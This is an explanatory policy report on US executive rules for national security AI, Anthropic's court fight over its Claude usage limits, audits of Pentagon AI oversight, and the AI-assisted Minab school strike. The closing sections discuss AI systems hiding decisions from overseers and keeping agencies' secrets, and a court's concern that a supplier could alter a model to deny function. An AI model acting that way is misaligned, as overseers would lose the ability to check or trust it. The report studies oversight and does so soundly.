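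Any president can withdraw these rules, but until then they can bind the officials below the president. A rule binds officials best when it states specifically what they may not do, and when breaking or waiving it leaves a record that someone else can find.

### NSM-25: a list of forbidden uses

The *National Security Memorandum on AI* entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies, classifies NSM-25 as applying mainly to the government, not to private companies. NSM-25's practical limits were in a separate framework that the White House published with it.

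The framework forbade some uses. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They could not use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained staff in charge of the estimates. They also had to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

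Other uses were labeled "high-impact", and agencies could go ahead with them if they took precautions. One example was classifying a person as a suspected terrorist or other security threat in a way that could affect the person's liberty, job or immigration status. The agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and keep monitoring the results. Its chief AI officer could waive a precaution in writing, for instance if it would interfere with critical operations. Each year the agency had to send the president's national security adviser a list of its high-impact uses, including those under a waiver.

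Trump did not rescind NSM-25 until June 2026, so the framework was still formally in force when the war with Iran began. Its rule on casualty estimates would have covered any AI used to make them in the campaign. No public evidence shows whether commanders applied the rule.

### M-25-21: safeguards for civilian agencies

M-25-21 has no list of forbidden uses. It treats AI as high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. It presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including risk assessments of individuals by law enforcement.

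Before running such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not build the system reviews the assessment, and an official accepts the remaining risk. The agency must then monitor the system, keep a human able to intervene, and offer people harmed by a decision a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring existing high-impact uses up to this standard or stop them.

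An agency can avoid these duties in several ways. Its chief AI officer can waive them, on much the same grounds as under NSM-25, but must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. The agency can also decide, with written reasons, that a listed use is not high-impact, or run the system as a small pilot. All three leave paperwork that an auditor can request. The agency can also avoid the memorandum entirely by classifying the system as a national security system.

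### NSPM-11: accountability without a checklist

The White House text of NSPM-11 prohibits national security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". It also requires them to respect civil liberties and the laws that protect Americans' privacy when they use AI.

This ban adds very little to existing law. Unlawful surveillance was already forbidden, and surveillance that the right official has approved is not unauthorised. NSM-25's ban was also narrow, because it covered only tracking people "solely" for their speech, but an auditor could at least check a system's inputs against it.

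NSPM-11 makes commanders, directors and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for meeting these obligations, but they are also the people most likely to want a new system. The memorandum gives no role to inspectors general, civil liberties officers or chief AI officers, so under its terms only the commanders' own superiors could hold them to account.

The memorandum's most detailed control concerns suppliers. Agency heads must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company may have the capability to prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year to keep such a supplier. The agency head must personally report the exception in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days, whereas no comparable reporting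 rule applies to an agency that starts using AI to watch Americans.

NSPM-11 calls for a good deal of testing. It directs agencies to make sure their systems are reliable and controllable, and it ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to propose standard test methods. Such testing can show that a model does what its operators intend, but not whether they should be using it for that purpose.

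Under its final clause, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. This wording is standard, and NSM-25 ended the same way, so a person whom an agency wrongly flagged could not have sued under either. The June 2026 change was to how much an inspector general or a congressional committee could check. The privacy group EPIC was harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), writing that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

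The administration justifies the change by arguing that NSM-25 slowed the adoption of AI. In a White House fact sheet, it calls the memorandum outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and for leaving the military dependent on a single supplier. The military did depend on one supplier, but NSM-25 did not require agencies to buy from one company, and the Pentagon could have added vendors without dropping the list of forbidden uses.

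### One model under each set of rules

Suppose the Department of Homeland Security wants a model that merges the department's records with social media posts and location data bought from brokers, then flags Americans for investigation. The department itself first has to decide whether this meets the definition of a national security system, which depends on what the system is for. The tool could qualify if it were used to find terrorists, but not if it were used to find benefit fraud.

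If the model had been a national security system before June 2026, the framework would have forbidden it only if it tracked people solely for exercising their rights. A model that counted attendance at a protest as one signal among fifty would probably have been allowed. It would then have been high-impact, because it labels people as possible threats.

Under M-25-21, the model would almost certainly count as high-impact too. The right to appeal would help less than it seems, because people rarely learn that an agency has flagged them for investigation. If an investigator looks into someone and drops the case, there may also be no decision to appeal. The public would be more likely to learn about the system than under the other two rules, though a published waiver summary might be only a few lines long.

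Under NSPM-11, the department's lawyers would have to decide whether the surveillance was lawful. Government agencies have argued that they can buy location data without the warrant they would need to demand it from a phone company. If the lawyers accept that argument, the ban does not apply, and nothing else in the memorandum would prevent the surveillance.

| | NSM-25 and its framework | M-25-21 | NSPM-11 |
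|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Rescinded 5 June 2026 | In force | In force |
| Who must approve | Agency officials, after a risk assessment | An official who accepts the risk, after an independent review inside the agency | Nobody specified; the agency head is accountable |
| Who may waive safeguards | Chief AI officer | Chief AI officer | No specific safeguards to waive |
| Who would know | Agency leaders and the national security adviser | The budget office, and the public through summaries | The chain of command |

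An agency that wants to avoid scrutiny therefore has a good reason to call the model a national security system, and a stronger one now than under NSM-25. The department's privacy staff are most likely to object to the label, and in 2025 Homeland Security set out to eliminate nearly all the jobs in its civil liberties office.

### The rules that were due in September

Much depends on documents that NSPM-11 ordered but did not contain. It set these deadlines:

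- By 3 September 2026, a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, from the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body. It should include reporting requirements and match M-25-21 as far as is "appropriate".
- By the same date, a classified annex and an updated Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons.
- By 3 October, new purchasing procedures to bring in the most advanced models quickly, and the proposed test methods.

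The new governance policy could address most of the criticism. If it copied M-25-21's impact assessments and waiver reports, the Homeland Security model would face much the same checks however it was labeled. But it is unclear whether the policy has been issued, and a classified annex might take effect without any announcement.

NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance without waiting for the replacement. Agencies' own policies stayed in place, but for at least part of the summer no government-wide list of forbidden uses covered AI in national security systems. An administration that mainly wanted better safeguards could have kept the old list until the new policy was ready.

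### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is the best-known American rule on military AI. The department issued it in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

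A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive's wording is looser, because a commander may exercise appropriate judgement by deciding to launch a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

The directive also covers fewer systems than is often assumed. It applies to weapons, in particular those that can select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. A model that ranks a thousand targets for officers to approve is not such a weapon, even if the officers approve nearly all of them. The definition of an autonomous weapon therefore affects which systems need a senior review, but there is no agreed definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues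 for updating the directive's definitions instead of rewriting them.

The law firm Crowell & Moring warned its clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth asking what the department was considering, and had not received a reply when NOTUS published its article. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon (and is not the former inspector general of the same name), was less worried. He told NOTUS that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons.

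By early December, three months after the deadline, the department seems not to have published an updated directive, though it may have finished one. Meanwhile it has gone ahead with the forces the directive is supposed to govern. On 2 December Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on an internal memo about a new command that Hegseth had proposed exactly two months earlier.

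### Anthropic refuses "any lawful use"

The government can't rewrite a limit in a supplier's contract on its own, as it can an executive rule. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest test so far of whether such a limit holds.

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

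In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made similar wording compulsory in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

The company's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written to address what AI made possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

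Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The second threat treated Anthropic as essential, even though the first treated it as a danger to national security.

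Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to comply. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The war with Iran started the following day, while Claude was still in use.

On 4 March Anthropic received two letters designating it a supply chain risk under two different statutes. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Michael's supporting memorandum cited Anthropic's refusal of the contract term and its ability to alter the model. It also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software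 stop working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Press reports that the company put into the record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the statutes to the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. Trump's order went further, and would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website. Lin thought the wider measures looked like punishment for criticising the government in the press, which would violate the First Amendment.

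Lin made the ruling final on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept secret access to models running on classified systems, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust the company. She noted that the department had kept negotiating after the designation and had told Anthropic "we are very close here".

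The Washington appeals court reached the opposite conclusion under the other statute, a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. In April it refused to suspend the designation because it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a supplier is a risk, whatever its motives, if it might manipulate its product to deny the government a function. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. On this view, a company's safety training could make it a risk.

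Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or face the same label. Katsas was reasonably concerned that the military depends on software that its maker keeps changing. But the Pentagon depends on every other supplier of frontier models in the same way, so this concern does not explain why it singled out Anthropic, which differed from the others in refusing the clause.

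The designation under the 2018 law therefore still stands, and Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. On 3 September, Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described a gap between the Pentagon's position on the blacklist and that of the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

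On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

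### What a supplier's limit is worth

Anthropic's restrictions were stricter than any of the executive's rules. If a Pentagon intelligence agency had wanted to run the flagging model on Claude, Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans might well have ruled it out. Under NSM-25 the agency would have needed safeguards, and under NSPM-11 the test is whether the use is lawful.

Lin found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its restrictions on the Pentagon's use of its model and could not directly see how the model was used. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores. The company would probably have learned that an analyst had broken the terms only from someone inside the government. A supplier's limits therefore depend on the same compliance staff and inspectors general as executive rules do.

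It is also unknown whether the limits stopped anything. The Pentagon denied any interest in the two prohibited uses, but in the week a war began, it was willing to lose its only vendor on the most classified networks rather than promise in a contract to avoid those uses. The limits therefore made work for leaders, who had to find and clear replacements, but there is no known case in which the limits narrowed a use.

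The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed what it describes as the only brief supporting the government in the Washington case. It agrees with the administration that a supplier should have no "private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic's supporters in the same court were more varied and included the Cato Institute, former service secretaries, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

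AFPI's argument is weaker because the government's own lawyers are often the only judges of what is lawful in a secret programme. The Pentagon's refusal and its new rules both remove promises that went beyond the law, so Posner and Vermeule would expect outsiders to trust the Pentagon less.

Suppliers now have less reason to insist on limits. Anthropic's replacements work under a department policy that requires "any lawful use" wording, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to drop companies that repeatedly resist. If the appeals court's decision stands, a supplier that enforces its own terms also risks the label Anthropic received. A company with enough other customers could still refuse but would have to expect years in court.

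The dispute also shows how the executive's internal checks worked on a decision that its leaders cared about. The Pentagon's own vetting had cleared Anthropic, and before 2 March its records identified no supply chain risk from the company. The four-page memorandum containing the government's whole rationale came after the president and Hegseth announced their decision on 27 February. Congress had required the Pentagon to consider less drastic measures before using the label, and in the California case the department conceded procedural errors. No internal reviewer is known to have delayed the designation because of these errors. Reviewers may have objected in private, but it was a judge who set the designation aside.

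Congress could put some of these limits into law so that neither a new memorandum nor a change of supplier would remove them. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, or to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement. It would also write some of the testing rules in Directive 3000.09 into law and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill does not define appropriate human judgement, and it had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it.

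Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI may be out of date six months after it is written. That is a fair reason to leave technical detail to directives that the Pentagon can revise every year. It is a weaker reason to leave out the prohibitions, since a ban on tracking people for their political activity does not depend on which model an agency uses.

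## How AI oversight offices and auditors have performed

A rule on AI has little effect unless someone has the time and authority to apply it. The fullest public account of how such people have fared is GAO's review of the Pentagon's responsible-AI programme, published on 14 October 2026 after two years of work.

### The Pentagon's responsible-AI programme

"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The Secretary of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the deputy secretary added six broad tenets in May 2021. In 2022 the department issued a plan with 64 tasks for putting them into practice. According to GAO, the central AI office writes the guidance under this plan, and the military services and agencies do most of the work with their own staff. One of the first tasks they completed was naming leaders for the remaining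 tasks.

By April 2026, when the plan was four years old, the AI office's own records still listed 29 of its 64 tasks (45 per cent) as unfinished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). That count treats small and large tasks alike, so it doesn't measure how much protection was missing. A 2023 memo authorised only ten posts for the division running the plan, including an AI ethicist. Seven of the ten were empty in February 2026, and officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill them while the office was restructuring.

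The department also has a Responsible AI Working Council, where the services and agencies are supposed to solve shared problems. It did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Meanwhile, officials at four parts of the department ran into problems they thought the council could have helped with. Air Force staff, for instance, had trouble getting examples of good practice from other services while building their own oversight structure.

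The council started meeting again in August 2025, while GAO was still gathering evidence. The audit may have prompted this, but nothing public shows that it did. The council still has no charter that sets out who does what or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

The department moved the AI office down the hierarchy in the same month. In 2021 it had placed the office directly below the deputy secretary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary at the time, later said she wanted the office to be "empowered". Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, defended the 2025 move in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying it let the office "move much more quickly". That may well be true of buying and deploying AI, but the move also put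 one more official between the Secretary and the reviewers who check AI, and that official's main job is to develop new technology.

The January 2026 strategy also changed what the staff were supposed to promote. GAO reports that under the strategy, Responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Anthropic's two restrictions on Claude were policies of this kind. A reviewer who followed this definition would have to treat a supplier's safeguards as defects.

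### What ten cases can show

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each: the five military services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, and three agencies that handle intelligence, satellite imagery and threats from weapons of mass destruction. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, and GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

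| Question about the AI use | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Do any of its requirements match the responsible-AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes; three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes; four said no |
| Does guidance set up an oversight body? | Nine had done this or begun to |
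| Does guidance set up oversight activities? | Seven had taken steps |

Nearly all of the ten had created an oversight body or started to, but four could not point to a single requirement for their system that matched the tenets. Those systems may still be safe, because engineers can build in good tests without using the department's vocabulary. The answers on monitoring are more worrying, because an official who doesn't know whether anyone will check a system's outputs probably can't count on anyone doing it.

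Two of the written answers describe problems that more staff would not solve. The Marine Corps said the responsible-AI tools were not available on classified networks, where the department does some of its most sensitive work. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of its suppliers' proprietary models.

GAO warned that the ten cases do not represent the department as a whole. They make up less than 3 per cent of the 378 uses on the department's list, and officials believed the true total was higher. In a random sample of ten, finding four uses without matching requirements would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. GAO's sample was not random, so even that wide range doesn't strictly apply. The survey shows that a gap exists and what kind of gap it is, but not how common it is or whether the Army does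 better than the Navy.

The survey also relied on officials' accounts of their own systems. It closed five months before the January 2026 strategy sped up adoption, so it measured oversight when adoption was slower than it is now.

### Earlier audits and their results

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found that the office was overdue on required work. Robert Storch, the inspector general, described the evaluation as part of a series on the department's use of AI. About ten weeks later, President Trump dismissed Storch along with other inspectors general, though nothing suggests that the evaluation was the reason.

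GAO had also made earlier recommendations to the office. One was that the Pentagon define its AI workforce, since it can't plan for testers and reviewers without knowing who they are. The department partly agreed, and in August 2024 it promised to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had sent GAO nothing further. GAO also recommended a process for deciding whether to update the department's AI strategy, and in March 2024 the office responded with guidance that created an annual review. The FBI had responded to its inspector general in much the same way, completing the written procedures first and leaving the harder changes for later.

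The department agreed by email to both recommendations in the 2026 report, which called for a charter for the council and action on staffing. GAO set no deadline for either. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out the older recommendations, which suggests that GAO expects little from agreement alone.

### Civilian agencies and their lists

Outside the Pentagon, auditors usually begin with the inventory of AI uses that each agency has to publish. GAO's 2023 review of 23 large civilian agencies found errors in these inventories. Later safeguards depend on the inventory, so if an agency leaves a system off it, nobody will ask whether the system is high-impact, write an impact assessment for it or report a waiver.

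The Department of Veterans Affairs shows why agencies may struggle to follow the rules even when they want to. Its AI uses increased between 2023 and 2024, and it told GAO that it had difficulty complying with federal AI policy, hiring AI staff and securing sensitive data. An agency that reports such problems openly is in some ways easier to oversee than one that reports none.

The same caution applies to the April 2026 deadline for bringing high-impact civilian systems up to standard. An agency might issue few waivers because it had met every requirement, or because it had decided that few of its systems were high-impact. A list of systems that agencies switched off because they could not meet the deadline, with the reasons, would be better evidence that it had constrained them.

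### The school at Minab

The strike on the girls' school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war is a harder test of oversight because the consequences of failure were so severe. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two American cruise missiles killed 157 people, 123 of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime.

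The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013, according to ProPublica. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that US military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some staff at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had also cut the time needed to compile a target list from hours to minutes.

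*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) recounts what three sources told CNN: alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform prompted users to recheck old intelligence, and senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency". The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school. It traces the problem to ageing databases run by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had been slow to move to a replacement. The agency did not directly address the flaws and described its analysts' work as thorough.

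Nobody has reported that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the AI systems had mostly done what they were designed to do, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up. The main dispute is therefore how much the software contributed to a mistake that people could have made without it. In 2015, for example, the crew and commanders of an American gunship mistook a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban target, and the gunship destroyed it, killing 42 people.

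Maven seems to have made the old error more dangerous in two ways. It turned a stale record into a recommendation, which looks more like a judgement than a database entry does. It also produced recommendations so quickly that checking each one became the slowest step, which gave hurried commanders a reason to skip it. A test of the software alone might have missed both problems, because the software may have handled a wrong record as it should.

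### The staff who might have checked

The Pentagon had been building a team of specialists to catch this kind of error. The civilian-harm programme that began in 2022 had about 200 staff, according to ProPublica. They were supposed to map where civilians lived and worked before a campaign, and to check and update the list of sites the military must not strike, such as schools and hospitals. Former staff said this work on Iran would have begun months before the war.

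By then most of them had left. Former staff told ProPublica that about 90 per cent of the programme had disappeared. Central Command, which ran the campaign, had cut its team from ten people to one, though it later refilled a few posts to help with the war. The programme's hub, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The Bloomberg sources said no civilian-harm specialist assessed the Minab site before the strike, and linked this partly to the cuts.

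The Pentagon's inspector general found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives. That month the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary each proposed that Hegseth eliminate or greatly reduce the center. As of April 2026 he had not announced a decision, but officials had acted as if he had. The steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped paying for a database of civilian harm that was due to start operating in October 2025. One official at a regional command told the evaluators that the command did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. In this case leaders disabled an overseer without giving an order that anyone could challenge.

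It is less certain that a full team would have saved the school. DoD OIG found that the programme had serious weaknesses before the cuts. Many offices could not find qualified staff, the steering committee did not name who was responsible for each task until December 2024, and only three of ten commands could show that they had even partly considered civilians in their war plans. Commanders who bypassed warnings in the software might also have bypassed a specialist. A defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's staff would have sidelined even a fully staffed center. Critics of the programme argue that the laws of war already protect civilians and that more review would slow commanders down. Still, the school's use had been visible on maps for over a decade, and checking such sites was the specialists' job, so they would have had a good chance of finding the error if asked.

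The inspector general's office deserves some credit for its timing. It opened the evaluation on its own initiative at the end of 2024 and gave the Joint Staff its preliminary findings in July 2025, seven months before the strike. But the final report did not come out until May 2026. It recommended a plan for complying with the federal law on civilian casualties, and the under secretary for policy did not agree that the department needed one. A former official at the center called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Just Security noted concerns about the political independence of the inspector general who took office during the evaluation, but said many of the findings matched outside research. The report's criticisms were severe enough that the charge of a whitewash seems unfair, and its larger weakness is that it led to so little change.

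### The inquiry that the public cannot read

After a notable strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit the target and what it did. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the available intelligence to work out what happened more broadly. Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that officials finished the first two stages within a week of the Minab strike, and that these indicated the US was responsible. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage.

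Cohen's sources traced this to the agency's third-stage review of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, which contradicted the president's claim to have "obliterated" them. Hegseth and the White House were furious, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. One source said leaders did not want a repeat. A US official said instead that a separate investigation by a general outside Central Command was meant to replace the third stage, though other sources thought both could have gone ahead.

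The general submitted the findings to Central Command in April, and the command has held them since. An official said the failures went back years and needed further study. According to Cohen's sources, only a few officers could see what the service members involved in the strike had told investigators, although that information might have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes while the war went on.

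By September, leaked findings from the unreleased review reportedly listed outdated intelligence, fewer civilian-harm staff and reliance on Maven as contributing causes, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). If that is accurate, internal investigators did find the problem, including AI's role in it.

Congress has not been able to get the review released. In June senators tried to block Hegseth's travel money until he handed it over (Associated Press, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In July about two dozen Democratic senators wrote to demand it. In October people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, after the elections on 3 November. Secrecy can be reasonable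 while an investigation is unfinished, but the senators asked only for an unclassified account. Voters did not have one before the elections, which weakens the argument that elections will hold a president to account for what the military does with AI.

The table applies the five questions to the three Pentagon cases.

| | Responsible-AI programme | Civilian-harm programme | Minab strike |
|---|---|---|---|
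| Did an overseer learn of the problem? | Yes; officials told GAO | Yes; the inspector general opened an evaluation | Yes; within a week |
| Could outsiders read the findings? | Yes | Yes, with redactions | No; only leaks |
| Did the practice change? | The council meets again; most posts were still empty in February 2026 | No; main recommendations unresolved in May 2026 | No public sign of it, beyond plans for more AI |
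| Who pushed for change? | GAO, for Congress | The inspector general and some members of Congress | Members of Congress and the press |
| How long did it take? | Two years to a report | Fifteen months from the first cuts to a report | Nine months without a published finding |

After press reports about the faulty databases, the Pentagon announced an initiative using AI agents. Some targeting experts hope that automated checks against public maps will flag sites such as the school for a person to review. This could work well, since a map already showed the school. It would also need someone with the time to review the flags and the authority to take a site off the list, since commanders bypassed the flags they had in February.

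### A tool that the reviewers built

There seems to be no public case in which an internal reviewer stopped an AI system that Pentagon leaders wanted. In the closest thing to a success, reviewers changed one. While its staff was shrinking, the Civilian Protection Center used Maven's rapid spread through the military to advance a tool that gives commands a fuller picture of the civilians around a target. A defence official told The Intercept that it provided a "better layer of protection". The center also built a prototype AI assistant that helps staff analyse information about civilians. In an Army exercise, the assistant cut assessment time by 97 per cent, and several more units asked for it.

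The reviewers influenced an AI deployment without a court, a leak or a hearing, and they were the kind of expert staff that Katyal wanted inside agencies. But they succeeded by offering commanders something faster, without having to refuse them anything, so this was not a constraint by the definition used for the other cases. The 97 per cent figure measures speed, not accuracy, and no public evidence shows whether Central Command used either tool to choose targets in Iran. A quick assessment based on the same outdated records would have accepted the school at Minab as a military site.

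## Whether frontier AI makes internal oversight harder or easier

The Pentagon's reviewers were mostly checking work that people still did or at least approved. Agencies are now handing more of that work to software. The federal inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, and agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Many of these are probably modest tools, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that AI agents already act too fast and too often for any official to review each action. Some legal scholars expect AI to hide decisions from overseers and to replace the colleagues who used to warn overseers. Others think software will be easier to check than people.

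### Secrecy around systems that nobody can fully explain

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former National Security Council lawyer, calls the use of AI in national security decisions a "double black box". The outer box is secrecy, which hides the decisions from the public, most of Congress and many officials. The inner box is the AI itself, because even a model's designers often can't explain why it gave a particular answer. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she concludes that even the officials who make these decisions cannot fully understand how they are made.

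*Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from a 2025 book, describes how AI can make it harder for agency lawyers to review operations. A lawyer reviewing a planned raid can ask analysts what they relied on, but if a model found the target, the lawyer may not know which factors it weighed. The data a contractor used to train the model is also hard to trace, so the lawyer may not be able to tell whether an agency collected some of it without a required warrant. Engineers, who may know little law, decide questions such as which outcomes the model should prioritize. Even without AI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the surveillance court.

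Deeks also expects AI to make it harder to assign blame. Secrecy can already hide which agency carried out a drone strike. If a model contributed to a mistaken strike, the developer, the people who supplied the data and the officer who approved the target could all blame one another. An inspector general might establish what happened and still struggle to say who should fix it.

Disputes between agencies could become less useful too. In the interview *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Deeks predicted that power would move towards heavy users of AI such as the Pentagon and the CIA, and away from the State, Justice and Treasury Departments. She called this a hypothesis and said she had no direct evidence for it. Katyal wanted the State Department to have a say on military plans, but its lawyers can't contribute much if nobody there can question a targeting model. Deeks's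 interviewer, University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein, doubted that power would shift this way, because the State Department and the Treasury do a lot of analysis that AI could help with. If they bought good tools of their own, they might become better at challenging the Pentagon.

Leaks are another check that may weaken. *Secrecy Surrogates* (Deeks, 2020) lists leakers and whistleblowers, congressional committees and the courts as the three traditional checks on the misuse of secrecy, though it describes all three as limited. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) notes that the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison and in the NSA's phone records programme came to light because people spoke up. AI systems will not report abuses by default, since agencies will want them to keep secrets, so officials might prefer to use AI for their most controversial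 work. Fewer people would then know about that work, though they would still include the engineers who maintain the system. Deeks hopes that employees of AI companies will report abuses, but they may see very little of how an agency uses their company's model.

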